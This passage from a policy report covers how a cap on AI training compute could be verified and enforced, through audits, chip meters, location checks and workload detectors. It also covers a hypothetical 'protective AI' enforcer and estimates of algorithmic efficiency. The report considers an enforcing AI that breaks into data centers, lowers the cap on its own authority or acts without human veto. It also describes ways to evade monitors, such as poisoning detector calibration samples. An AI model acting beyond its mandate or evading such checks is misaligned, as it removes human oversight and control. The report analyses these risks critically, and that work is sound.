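| 1,000,000 | 8.8 billion | 0.0064% | 0.64% |

With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, auditors can rule out a violation at a site of 10,000 chips after accounting for less than half of its hours, but with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, they have to account for more than 99%.

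*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed recent plan for such audits. It proposes that AI companies slow down by moving compute away from research that makes AI more capable, which requires a way to check that they have done so. Each company would log every job its chips run, recording the chip-hours, chip type, time and user. The entry for a research job would also include its code and data, and links to any other jobs that job started.

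The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and uses AI and people to classify the jobs. In one illustrative result, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute, customers use 19%, and 7% is idle. The company might publish these figures every two weeks, and an outside auditor would then verify them.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any restriction on AI development short of switching off the chips needs something similar. Otherwise a company can follow the rule on monitored chips and break it on others.

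Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their audit would withstand determined cheating. They believe additional measures could hold the error to about 6%. That would be enough for their purpose, which is to check whether a company has greatly reduced its capabilities research, but it would be less useful for a compute cap. If the error means that 6% of the compute could go to undisclosed purposes, a company with a million H100s could hide more than nine training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year. The percentage alone would not rule out such a run, but an auditor would have other evidence, since a run that size leaves traces in staff messages, data storage and the company's later products.

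Auditors can test a log by rerunning part of a declared job and comparing the results. A match is good evidence that the job happened as described. For this, rival countries need a data center that both trust with the code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The test also can't detect jobs that were never logged.

### Checking a chip's location

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a chip or server that report on how people use it or restrict what they can do with it. One of the simplest is a location check based on how long a signal takes to travel.

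A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the total time. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the reply sets a limit on the chip's distance:

*maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2*

If a chip takes 10 milliseconds to reply to a server, it is at most 1,500 kilometers from that server. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a late reply is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip.

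Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The H100 already has secure hardware that could sign the replies. Ansari therefore rates the software version as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Its security depends on keeping the chip's key secret, because anyone who got the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

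For a compute cap, location checks mainly support the registry, because they can show that chips an inspector once counted are still in the right part of the world. They can't show what the chips are computing, and they are too coarse to show whether two groups of chips in the same city belong to one cluster.

### Signed reports of what a chip ran

Attestation is a way for a chip to prove what software it loaded. As the chip starts up, secure hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider compares the fingerprint with that of an approved program. If the fingerprints match and the signature is valid, a genuine chip loaded that program.

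Nvidia has already built attestation into the H100, so that cloud customers can check that nobody is reading their data. Proving that a training run stayed under a cap is much harder. The approved program would have to count the operations correctly, and every chip in the run would have to take part. A large training run uses thousands of GPUs. According to Ansari, the existing versions don't cover jobs that use several GPUs together, although Nvidia has indicated that later products will. Ansari judges that attestation for this purpose still needs research and development.

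In a related method, proof of training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's parameters during training and records the data used between snapshots. A verifier can then repeat the training from one snapshot on the recorded data and check whether the result matches the next. In a design by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, chips would save fingerprints of their snapshots automatically, and inspectors would examine a sample of the chips. This would link the chips' activity to a particular model, which an enforcer needs to do to add up the compute from several stages of training. Nobody has yet developed a version of proof of training that is both efficient and provably secure.

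Several groups are building pilot verification systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists claims that these systems might prove, including that a company is using certain chips only for inference or that it is training with agreed code and data. Lui (2026) notes in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that many researchers want to start with inference because a FLOP limit on training is arguably harder to check. A rule that monitored chips may only run existing models would be easier to verify than a narrow cap, but it would end all training at those sites, including the small projects that the cap is supposed to leave alone.

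### Licenses that run out

The mechanism closest to a compute cap is a meter inside the chip combined with a license for a fixed number of operations. Ansari compares three designs.

The researcher James Petrie proposes distributing thousands of security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry the chip can't work without. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Spreading the blocks out makes no single one critical but leaves each physically exposed.

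Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) put the controls in a separate "guarantee processor", which sits with the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and monitors the chip's instructions and all data going in and out. If the processor detects tampering, it erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is a single point of failure. Nobody has worked out how much the design would slow the chip down.

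The cheapest option is to adapt the counters already in H100s, which track operations, memory use and communication to help programmers find problems. Their designers didn't expect the owner to be an adversary, so Ansari considers this the weakest design against someone determined to cheat.

Suppose a developer with 800 H100s gets a license for 10^24 FLOP. Combining features of the published designs, it might work as follows:

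1. Each chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority with its identifier.
2. The authority issues each chip a signed license for 1.25 × 10^21 operations, an equal share of the total. The license includes the chip's random number.
3. The chip checks the signature. It also checks the number, so the owner can't use an old license again.
4. As the chip works, the meter subtracts each operation from the allowance. At 50% utilization with 16-bit numbers, the allowance lasts about 29 days.
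5. When it reaches zero, the chip slows to 1% of its normal speed.

The last step comes from a scheme by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They point out that Intel has already sold a product that switches processor features on and off by license. At 1% of their speed, the 800 chips would do the work of eight, so they would need about eight years to perform another 10^24 FLOP. In Petrie's design, the chips would stop working properly.

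An expired license proves that the chips performed no more than 10^24 operations under it, but not that the whole training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP. A developer could train in stages with a new license every month and reach 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. It could also use several licensed clusters to train the same model. The authority would therefore need to know what the developer had produced with the last allowance before renewing a license, perhaps from audited logs or a proof of training.

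The meter must count operations rather than hours, so that a developer gains nothing by switching to 8-bit numbers. It would also count inference unless another mechanism could separate it from training, so a company that served customers on the same chips would have less left for training.

With a high cap, most owners would hardly notice the licenses. A thousand H100s running continuously for a year perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, less than a sixth of a 10^26 cap, so the authority could renew the owner's allowance automatically. But seven such owners could exceed the cap by combining their computing power.

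Whoever issues a renewable license can stop any work on the chips by refusing to renew it, including medical research or a government's own computing. Petrie and colleagues, who developed the FlexHEG proposal, suggest requiring approval from all or most of a chosen group of governments. They think fully automatic enforcement on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

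None of the three metering designs exists as a working system for enforcing such a limit. The H100 already has the counters, but the license checks and secure limits around them are only proposals.

### Limiting the links between chips

Training a large model requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a finished model mostly receives and produces text. Limiting the connections between groups of chips could therefore slow large-scale training without interfering much with ordinary use.

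In an ordinary training run, chips regularly share their calculations of how to adjust the model's parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of adjustments takes up about 200 gigabytes, at two bytes each. Sending it at 1 gigabyte per second would take more than three minutes, and training involves many thousands of such exchanges. A million tokens of text, by contrast, take up only a few megabytes.

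The US Commerce Department once asked for comments on a limit that would let chips communicate at full speed within an authorized group but at less than 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside it. Kulp and colleagues developed a similar proposal, the "Fixed Set", in which each chip would block fast connections to any chip outside its approved group. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips and consider the approach especially promising. It needs no access to anyone's code, and inspectors could apply it with minor changes to existing network equipment.

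Ansari is less optimistic. He rates limits on external equipment as near-term but calls limits built into the chips "speculative", because no such chips exist. He notes that nobody has published an analysis of what speed limit would prevent frontier training while allowing scientific computing. Newer training methods that exchange data less often weaken every version of the idea.

The limit would give inspectors evidence of a group of chips' capacity without requiring them to learn what its owner was working on. If they confirm that 128 H100s are effectively isolated, they know that the group alone would need about six months to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 50 years to reach 10^26.

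### Telling training from inference

Workload classification means trying to infer what chips are doing from outside signs, such as power use, network traffic and how busy each chip is. A machine-learning program uses these measurements to label the job as AI training or something else.

Ansari reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using data from jobs run on a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The people who ran those jobs weren't trying to hide anything. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on disguised jobs, so Ansari rates the method as deployable only where the data center cooperates.

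Even when nobody disguises their jobs, 95% accuracy is modest for this purpose. Suppose a data center runs 10,000 jobs, ten of which are large training runs, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs, along with about 500 harmless jobs. Inspectors could use the flags to choose which jobs to examine, but a flag would be a poor reason to shut a job down automatically.

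The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less clear. The attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning look like inference, so a classifier would have to recognize that they were being used to train the model. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would record whether a company later trains on a job's output, but the chips' power use would not reveal this.

### Readiness and tampering

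In Ansari's ratings, the tools available now are mostly administrative: cloud records, inspections, export controls and coarse power monitoring. But the tools that would do most to verify an international treaty, such as secure meters, proofs of training and off switches in the hardware, still need research and development.

According to Ansari, Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected leading chip companies to need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms. Getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years, so a program that started now would be ready between 2032 and 2034. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible but say early versions may have to sacrifice some security. Scher and Thiergart think that one version could be ready in under two years and that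 technicians could add it to existing chips.

Verifying a simpler rule may take less time. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers it possible now or soon to verify the amount and location of computing resources, and how their owners divide them between training and inference. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking compliance with rules for data centers appears possible within a few years, with a serious effort that includes installing special-purpose verification hardware. Both papers describe what governments could do if they committed to it, and no government has yet done so on the necessary scale.

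How secure the mechanisms have to be depends on who wants to defeat them. Ansari thinks existing techniques could deal with companies trying to avoid paperwork, since their main option is to interfere with software. Well-funded groups might attack the hardware, and Ansari suspects that Petrie's security blocks are too small to hold all the protection they would need. According to RAND, the security features in current GPUs don't protect the chip's own operation from physical attack.

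Governments have laboratories that could defeat the protection on a single chip, but repeating the work on thousands would be impractical. Ansari worries more that a government could compromise the design or manufacture of chips, affecting every chip produced. He concludes that a treaty doesn't require tamper-proof chips, but it does require that tampering leave evidence inspectors will find, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals and inspections to find out whether a country has diverted nuclear material.

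This standard makes sense for a treaty, where exposure brings sanctions and other pressure, but it is weaker protection against a rival AI. A developer with 80,000 H100s could disable the meters and reach 10^26 FLOP in a month. Inspectors who came twice a year might find the broken seals long after the rival had copied itself elsewhere. A protective AI that relied on evidence of tampering would need to receive it within days.

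### American chip law

The United States is close to requiring location checks on some chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad, within a year of the bill becoming law. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

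The bill's options include signals that confirm a chip's location and periodic inspections of the buyer's premises. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" doesn't require surprise visits. A buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could implement chip tracking. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays his account from an interview with MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine, so the evidence is one lawmaker's recollection, though it is consistent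 with Brass and Aarne's estimate that location checks would be cheap.

As of December 5, 2026, the act is not law. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled his support, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the measures needed to join the bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban the sale to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months.

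Another gap in export controls is that a Chinese company can use chips in a foreign data center without importing them. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

These measures would give an enforcer useful records and perhaps a working system of location checks. They restrict who may have chips, but not how much compute anyone may use to train a model. The Chip Security Act's location requirement applies to chips abroad, so it would not cover a cluster that an American company bought and used in the United States.

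### Chips already in use

New chips can come with meters and location checks, but developers already own many chips without them. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, so they disagree with people who expect the problem to solve itself as fast-growing production soon makes older chips a small share of the total. Eight hundred untracked H100s can still reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, even if millions of newer chips are monitored.

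Asking owners to bring in their chips voluntarily would miss those with the most reason to refuse. Barnett expects that governments might also stockpile chips before a ban took effect or refuse to let foreign inspectors see chips at military sites. Even an honest government would have trouble proving that it had no hidden chips.

Adding controls to old chips means finding the chips first. Scher and Thiergart describe fitting a secure processor alongside an existing chip, which requires physical access to the chip. A software update could add some functions remotely, but the owner could decline to install it. The first large task of enforcement would therefore be to find existing clusters and bring them into monitored facilities. A high cap makes this easier because only the larger clusters matter.

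Until better tools are ready, the only reliable option for inspectors who don't trust the available monitoring is to make sure the chips are switched off, which Barnett describes as a last resort. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers, and that verification tools would allow them to reopen. A shutdown would disrupt far more than the largest training runs the rule is meant to affect, since the same data centers run the AI models that more than a billion people use.

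## What changes when an AI enforces the limit

Chip records, meters and inspections produce evidence about a training run, but somebody has to decide whether the run breaks the rule and, if it does, stop it in time. In most proposals, governments do this through human inspectors. A protective AI could do some or all of this work. It would be faster and could watch every known site at once, but it would also hold powers that are hard to restrict to one use.

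### From declaration to appeal

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted shows what enforcement by people would involve. A developer planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP first declares it and provides the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility check the code, and training can't begin until both sides approve in writing. During training, an international technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

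Undeclared runs take longer to deal with. A government that suspects another of cheating can raise a concern, which the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge and five days to explain. Inspectors need the consent of the agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to inspect a suspected site. The host country must then let them in within 24 hours, but no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, countries may sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. The draft has no formal appeals process, but the council reviews each of these actions afterward.

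A cluster of 100,000 H100s passes 10^24 FLOP in seven hours but needs about a month to reach 10^26. Human procedures are therefore too slow to enforce a low cap, but they could enforce a high one if the inspectors learned of the site early.

An AI would speed up enforcement and handle more data. Ansari notes that physical inspections can't monitor a site continuously. Copies of an AI could watch every registered site day and night, compare each site's logs with its power use, and update a model's compute total whenever somebody trained it further.

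They could also search for hidden sites by combining sales records, building permits and satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has used public sources to find data centers housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch looked only for large facilities, so an AI with access to more records could probably find more sites. But small sites leave few traces, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the cap falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before any other part of enforcement.

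Stopping a run at a monitored site is comparatively easy. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes hardware that would automatically halt a run before it exceeded its authorized compute. At a hidden or defiant site, the AI would have to break into the computers, persuade somebody to cut the electricity, or use force.

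Acting quickly also makes mistakes easier to correct. An AI could pause a suspicious run, let the developer save the unfinished model, and leave the dispute to be settled later. Mistakenly pausing 80,000 chips for a day wastes 1.9 million chip-hours, but the developer can resume where it stopped. Enforcers who act late may have only sanctions or airstrikes left, which are much harder to undo. But an appeal decided by the same AI would be of little use, so someone else would have to be able to examine the evidence and order the AI to release the chips.

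### False alarms

An enforcer that watches everything will raise many false alarms. Suppose it checks a million workloads, ten of which break the rule. Its detector catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted work:

*true alarms = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10*

*false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000*

About 99% of the alarms are false because violations are so rare, even though the detector is rarely wrong. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) describes the same problem in the European Union's screening of travelers. Officials there have to check flagged passengers by hand, and false alarms put innocent people's privacy and their right to an effective legal remedy at risk.

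Some real detectors make more errors than this example assumes. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a classifier that uses readings such as a chip's temperature and power draw. It caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. About 97% of its alarms were correct, partly because 62% of the runs in the data were training. If only ten in a million workloads were violations, the same error rates would produce about 31,000 false alarms. The classifier's accuracy also fell as low as 43% against the hardest disguises.

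Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, got better results by recording the electric current a chip draws during permitted work and flagging anything that looked different. The system caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But Kimpson tested only one chip, and at the same false-alarm rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

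An AI could investigate thousands of alarms that would overwhelm human inspectors. If errors were random, running a second test with the same error rates would reduce 1,000 false alarms to one. In practice, the same harmless job may fail every time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three detection rules on an inference load that rises and falls at regular intervals, and all three classified it as training in every trial. A cheat can also tamper with the samples used to set the alarm level. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the original 340, the system stopped detecting one of the hidden training runs altogether.

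These detectors look for training of any size. Enforcing a narrow cap is easier, because most training is legal under it and the enforcer can ignore jobs too small to matter. If all 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count were as fast as an H100 and ran at 50% utilization, they would perform about 3 × 10^29 operations a year. The table shows how many runs of each size this would allow, and how many false alarms a detector would raise if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of them.

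| Size of run | Most runs possible in a year | False alarms in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 3,000 | 3 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 30,000 | 30 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 300,000 | 300 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 30 million | 30,000 |

Human inspectors could investigate three false alarms a year without help from an AI. The calculation assumes the enforcer can tell which chips are working together, which is harder if a developer is trying to hide it.

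### An inspector that reads confidential code

Reading a developer's code would resolve many alarms, but the code is among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart think human inspectors could be reviewing code within one or two years, at some risk to privacy and security. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where the United States has stationed full-time inspectors at every plant since 1978 (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Human inspectors inevitably remember what they see, but the operators of an AI inspector could restrict what it reports and erase its memory afterward.

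*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes running a model in a sealed computing environment, where it acts as a trusted intermediary. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores personal data unsafely, and the business doesn't want to reveal its code. The two sides agree on a model, the exact question and the permitted answers. The model reads the code, answers YES or NO, and retains nothing.

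An AI enforcing a compute cap could be asked whether a proposed run would take a model's total above 10^26 FLOP, counting all earlier stages. Ordinary software can do the addition, so the AI would be more useful for deciding what belongs in the total, for example by judging whether a job labeled as customer service was really generating training data. A single yes-or-no answer reveals almost nothing, but the answers to 20 well-chosen questions can distinguish among a million possibilities, so the two sides would also have to limit the number of questions.

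Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers weaker guarantees than cryptography, which rests on mathematical proofs. An attacker might also learn secrets from the system's timing or power use. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, to check solutions to a graph-coloring puzzle, it was right only 35% of the time. It did better when it wrote code to do the check. Current models are far more capable, but it is still best to use software for exact calculations.

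*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes the first working system of this kind. Duddu and He tested it on answering questions about private documents, comparing private lists and searching a private database, but not on inspecting code. Everyone who uses the system has to trust the chip's maker, and a Chinese developer might not accept an American chip as neutral.

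Scher raises the more basic difficulty of making sure the review happens every time it should. A developer could show the inspector harmless code and run something else, so the review has to link the code to evidence from the chips about what they ran. The AI also has to resist manipulation and must not sabotage the inspection. An aligned protective AI wouldn't sabotage it, but a developer can't assume the AI is aligned. The developer would have more protection if a separate model read the code in a sealed environment and sent the protective AI only the answer.

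### What counts as a computer

In the 2021 discussion of Yudkowsky's one-GPU limit, a participant asked how the nanomachines enforcing it would know what a computer was. If they destroyed everything capable of more than 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100, they would need an exception for humans. The participant didn't see why building an AI to do this would be much easier than solving the alignment problem.

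A cap on training compute avoids some of this trouble because the enforcer only has to find groups of machines large enough to exceed it. That also partly answers the objection that ordinary processors can do the work of GPUs. If an ordinary processor is 100 times slower than an H100, a developer would need 8 million of them to reach 10^26 FLOP in a month, which would be very hard to hide. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take 80,000, which might be mistaken for an ordinary data center.

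Another objection was that chip designers could learn what the enforcer looks for and make AI chips that appear harmless. Scher and colleagues accept that no clear line separates AI chips from others, so they would monitor any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents that its owner could set up to train or run AI. This rule covers mislabelled chips, but its examples include "every supercomputer", so climate scientists and physicists would come under monitoring too. Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary processors and consumer GPUs out of their analysis, and say more research is needed on whether these could be used to break an agreement.

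Each attempt to close a loophole gives the enforcer more to watch. It would have to examine chip designs to catch disguised chips before anyone uses them. Scher lists monitoring chip-design software as one possible way to enforce limits on research. The enforcer would also have to monitor private homes to catch volunteers who pool their home computers. A protective AI could forbid only the largest runs and still end up monitoring most of the world's computing.

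### Who may lower the cap

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. The body can also test models trained within the limits to check whether the thresholds are still low enough.

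If a protective AI could lower the cap on its own authority, its mandate would have no real limit. It would also always have a reason to lower the cap, because its only job is to prevent catastrophes. Each additional ban might reduce the risk a little, and the AI would give no weight to the lost research. It could therefore follow its mandate faithfully and still set the cap far too low. A safer arrangement would let the AI recommend changes and perhaps make emergency reductions that expire, while people who also care about the benefits of research make the lasting decisions. However, a government could then veto a necessary reduction because it wanted to train a rival itself.

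The power to stop training runs is harder to confine than the power to set the compute limit. An AI that can break into any defiant data center can probably also break into banks and power stations. The draft agreement forbids countries to use its enforcement powers for conquest or regime change, and requires them to state publicly what they are attacking and when they will stop. Those rules have some force because other countries can punish violations, but nobody could punish an AI strong enough to defeat every rival.

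One safeguard would be to let the AI find violations but let only people cut the power. At registered sites, this would give people a veto but add some delay. It wouldn't work against a government that refused to turn off its own data center. If the AI can act without human help in such cases, only its alignment restrains it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, expects that AI labor could make restraining AI development more feasible. He adds that any AI used for this must be safe.

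### Whether one project should stop all the others

Andrew Critch, the AI researcher who wrote *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, objects both to shutting down competitors by force and to planning to do so. A project must hold that intention long before it can act, which gives other laboratories and institutions reason to fear it and makes cooperation harder. Critch would prefer many institutions and states to bring about the same outcome step by step. A company could demonstrate surprising new abilities to influential outsiders, who might then support regulation. Humanity could also develop ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulses.

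John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied that governments have not banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, despite having plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations. He thinks banning it is an easier problem, partly because there is no giant economic incentive to continue the research. Yudkowsky asked who would control the electromagnetic pulses, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

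Wentworth also thought Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them to the difficulty of getting all major governments to act together. He believed aiming to act alone made success many times more likely. Critch answered that people who judge the act by itself overlook the harm caused beforehand by intending to do it. Someone else asked what the team would do after destroying the GPUs. They argued that every government would regard the team as an enemy, so its AI would have to be able to defeat all their armies, and the team would in effect become a world government.

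Wentworth's example of gain-of-function research is a good reason to doubt that governments will agree in time, but it doesn't show that force would work better. A secret plan to impose a compute cap would be open to Critch's objection, and if it leaked, rivals would have a reason to attack first. A cap that governments adopted openly, with an AI as their inspector, would largely avoid this problem. Some governments already have compute thresholds in their laws, so they would at least be extending a familiar kind of rule.

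Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, who co-wrote *How to Catch a GPU*, argues that plans to destroy or modify GPUs focus too much on hardware and not enough on people. If an AI destroyed the world's GPUs, people would want to build more. If it forbade this without convincing them, they would rebel, and it would have to suppress them permanently. An AI powerful enough to do that could prevent rivals in many other ways, so the GPUs would hardly matter.

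Barten proposes that an aligned superintelligence instead demonstrate what it could do without harming anyone, warn people that the next AI might kill or suppress them, and switch itself off. People could then decide for themselves whether to regulate AI. This respects their freedom, but it leaves them unprotected if they decide badly or too slowly. The demonstration might also encourage others to build their own superintelligence.

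A high compute cap provokes less resistance than a ban on GPUs because most people could carry on as before. But the few organizations it stops include some of the world's richest companies and perhaps the most powerful governments. The protective AI would need either their consent or the strength to overrule them.

### The protective AI's exemption

An AI strong enough to defeat any rival was probably trained with more compute than the cap allows. The same difficulty arises in plans where governments enforce a cap but let a single international project, sometimes called a Multinational AGI Consortium, train above it.

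A reader commenting on a draft AI treaty called it a very bad idea to exempt an international consortium from the compute cap. The argument for a cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and that includes the consortium as much as OpenAI or the US military. If the cap is low enough that exceeding it is clearly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If exceeding it might be dangerous, the same risk applies when the consortium does it. The reader thought people could accept a ban with no exceptions, but not one that let a supposedly more responsible group build what they could not.

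This argument is weaker against a protective AI that already exists and is aligned. The cap is then meant to stop rivals, so exempting the protective AI is consistent with that purpose. The AI could also keep running without an exemption, because a cap on training doesn't restrict inference. It would need an exemption only to continue its own training or to train a more capable successor. But further training could change its goals, so someone would have to establish that each new version was still aligned. Until then, the reader's objection would apply in full.

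Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the technical body would oversee any run exempted from the cap, and either the United States or China could veto the exemption. Upgrades to a protective AI could go through a similar process. Carlsmith thinks a system of restraint should probably leave room for approved projects, but warns that this tends to concentrate power. The concentration would be extreme if the approved project also policed everyone else. Whoever decided on upgrades would need their own way to test the new version, because they could not safely rely on the protective AI to judge its successor.

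## How better algorithms lower the compute a dangerous rival needs

A compute cap limits how many operations (FLOP) a developer may use, but researchers keep finding training methods that get more capability from each one. This capability per FLOP is called algorithmic efficiency. If it doubles, a developer can train an equally good model with half the compute. The term usually covers gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

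If a model with a certain level of ability takes C0 FLOP to train today, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

*C(t) = C0 / g^t*

With g = 3, a model that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 the year after. Researchers also describe this change as growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. A developer that uses 10^26 FLOP every year would triple its effective compute annually, but an enforcer counting operations would see no change.

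Barnett warns that if algorithms improve enough, developers could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. He thinks rules based on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer GPU were enough to train one.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an early estimate of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training. They found that by 2019, developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, with 1/44 of the training compute. The compute needed had fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

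The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold drop each year. The paper analyzed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, using a statistical model to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger models and more data.

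One of those researchers, Anson Ho, later described the weaknesses of this work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The statistical model assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any time, which is false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64.

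*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead compared training compute with time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, within two families of models. It got about 3.5.

Aaron Scher gives the highest estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He compared models from 2023 to 2025 using an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to them to estimate how fast the compute needed was falling. The weighted average across these lines was a factor of 57 a year, which he rounds to 60, and the median was 16.

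The individual lines ranged from about 2 to about 30,000, so the method is very sensitive to particular models. For example, Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one score level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 had used a lot of compute, not because training had become that much more efficient in a week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and another large model, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. His overall guess was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

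Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also do more of their computing after training. But Shah agreed that 3 was too low for this kind of progress, and his forecast for the following year was close to Scher's.

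Ho reviewed these and other estimates, including those from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 study he co-wrote, which got 6, 10 or 20 depending on the method. His best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He admits that his guess might change from day to day.

| Source | Yearly gain (g) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | Compute needed to match a 2012 image model |
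| Ho and colleagues | 3 | Statistical model of pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 | Compute and time horizon in two model families |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6, 10 or 20 | Three ways of relating benchmark scores to compute |
| Ho | 10 | Judgment based on earlier estimates |
| Scher | 16 or 57 | Least compute used to reach each benchmark score, 2023–2025 |

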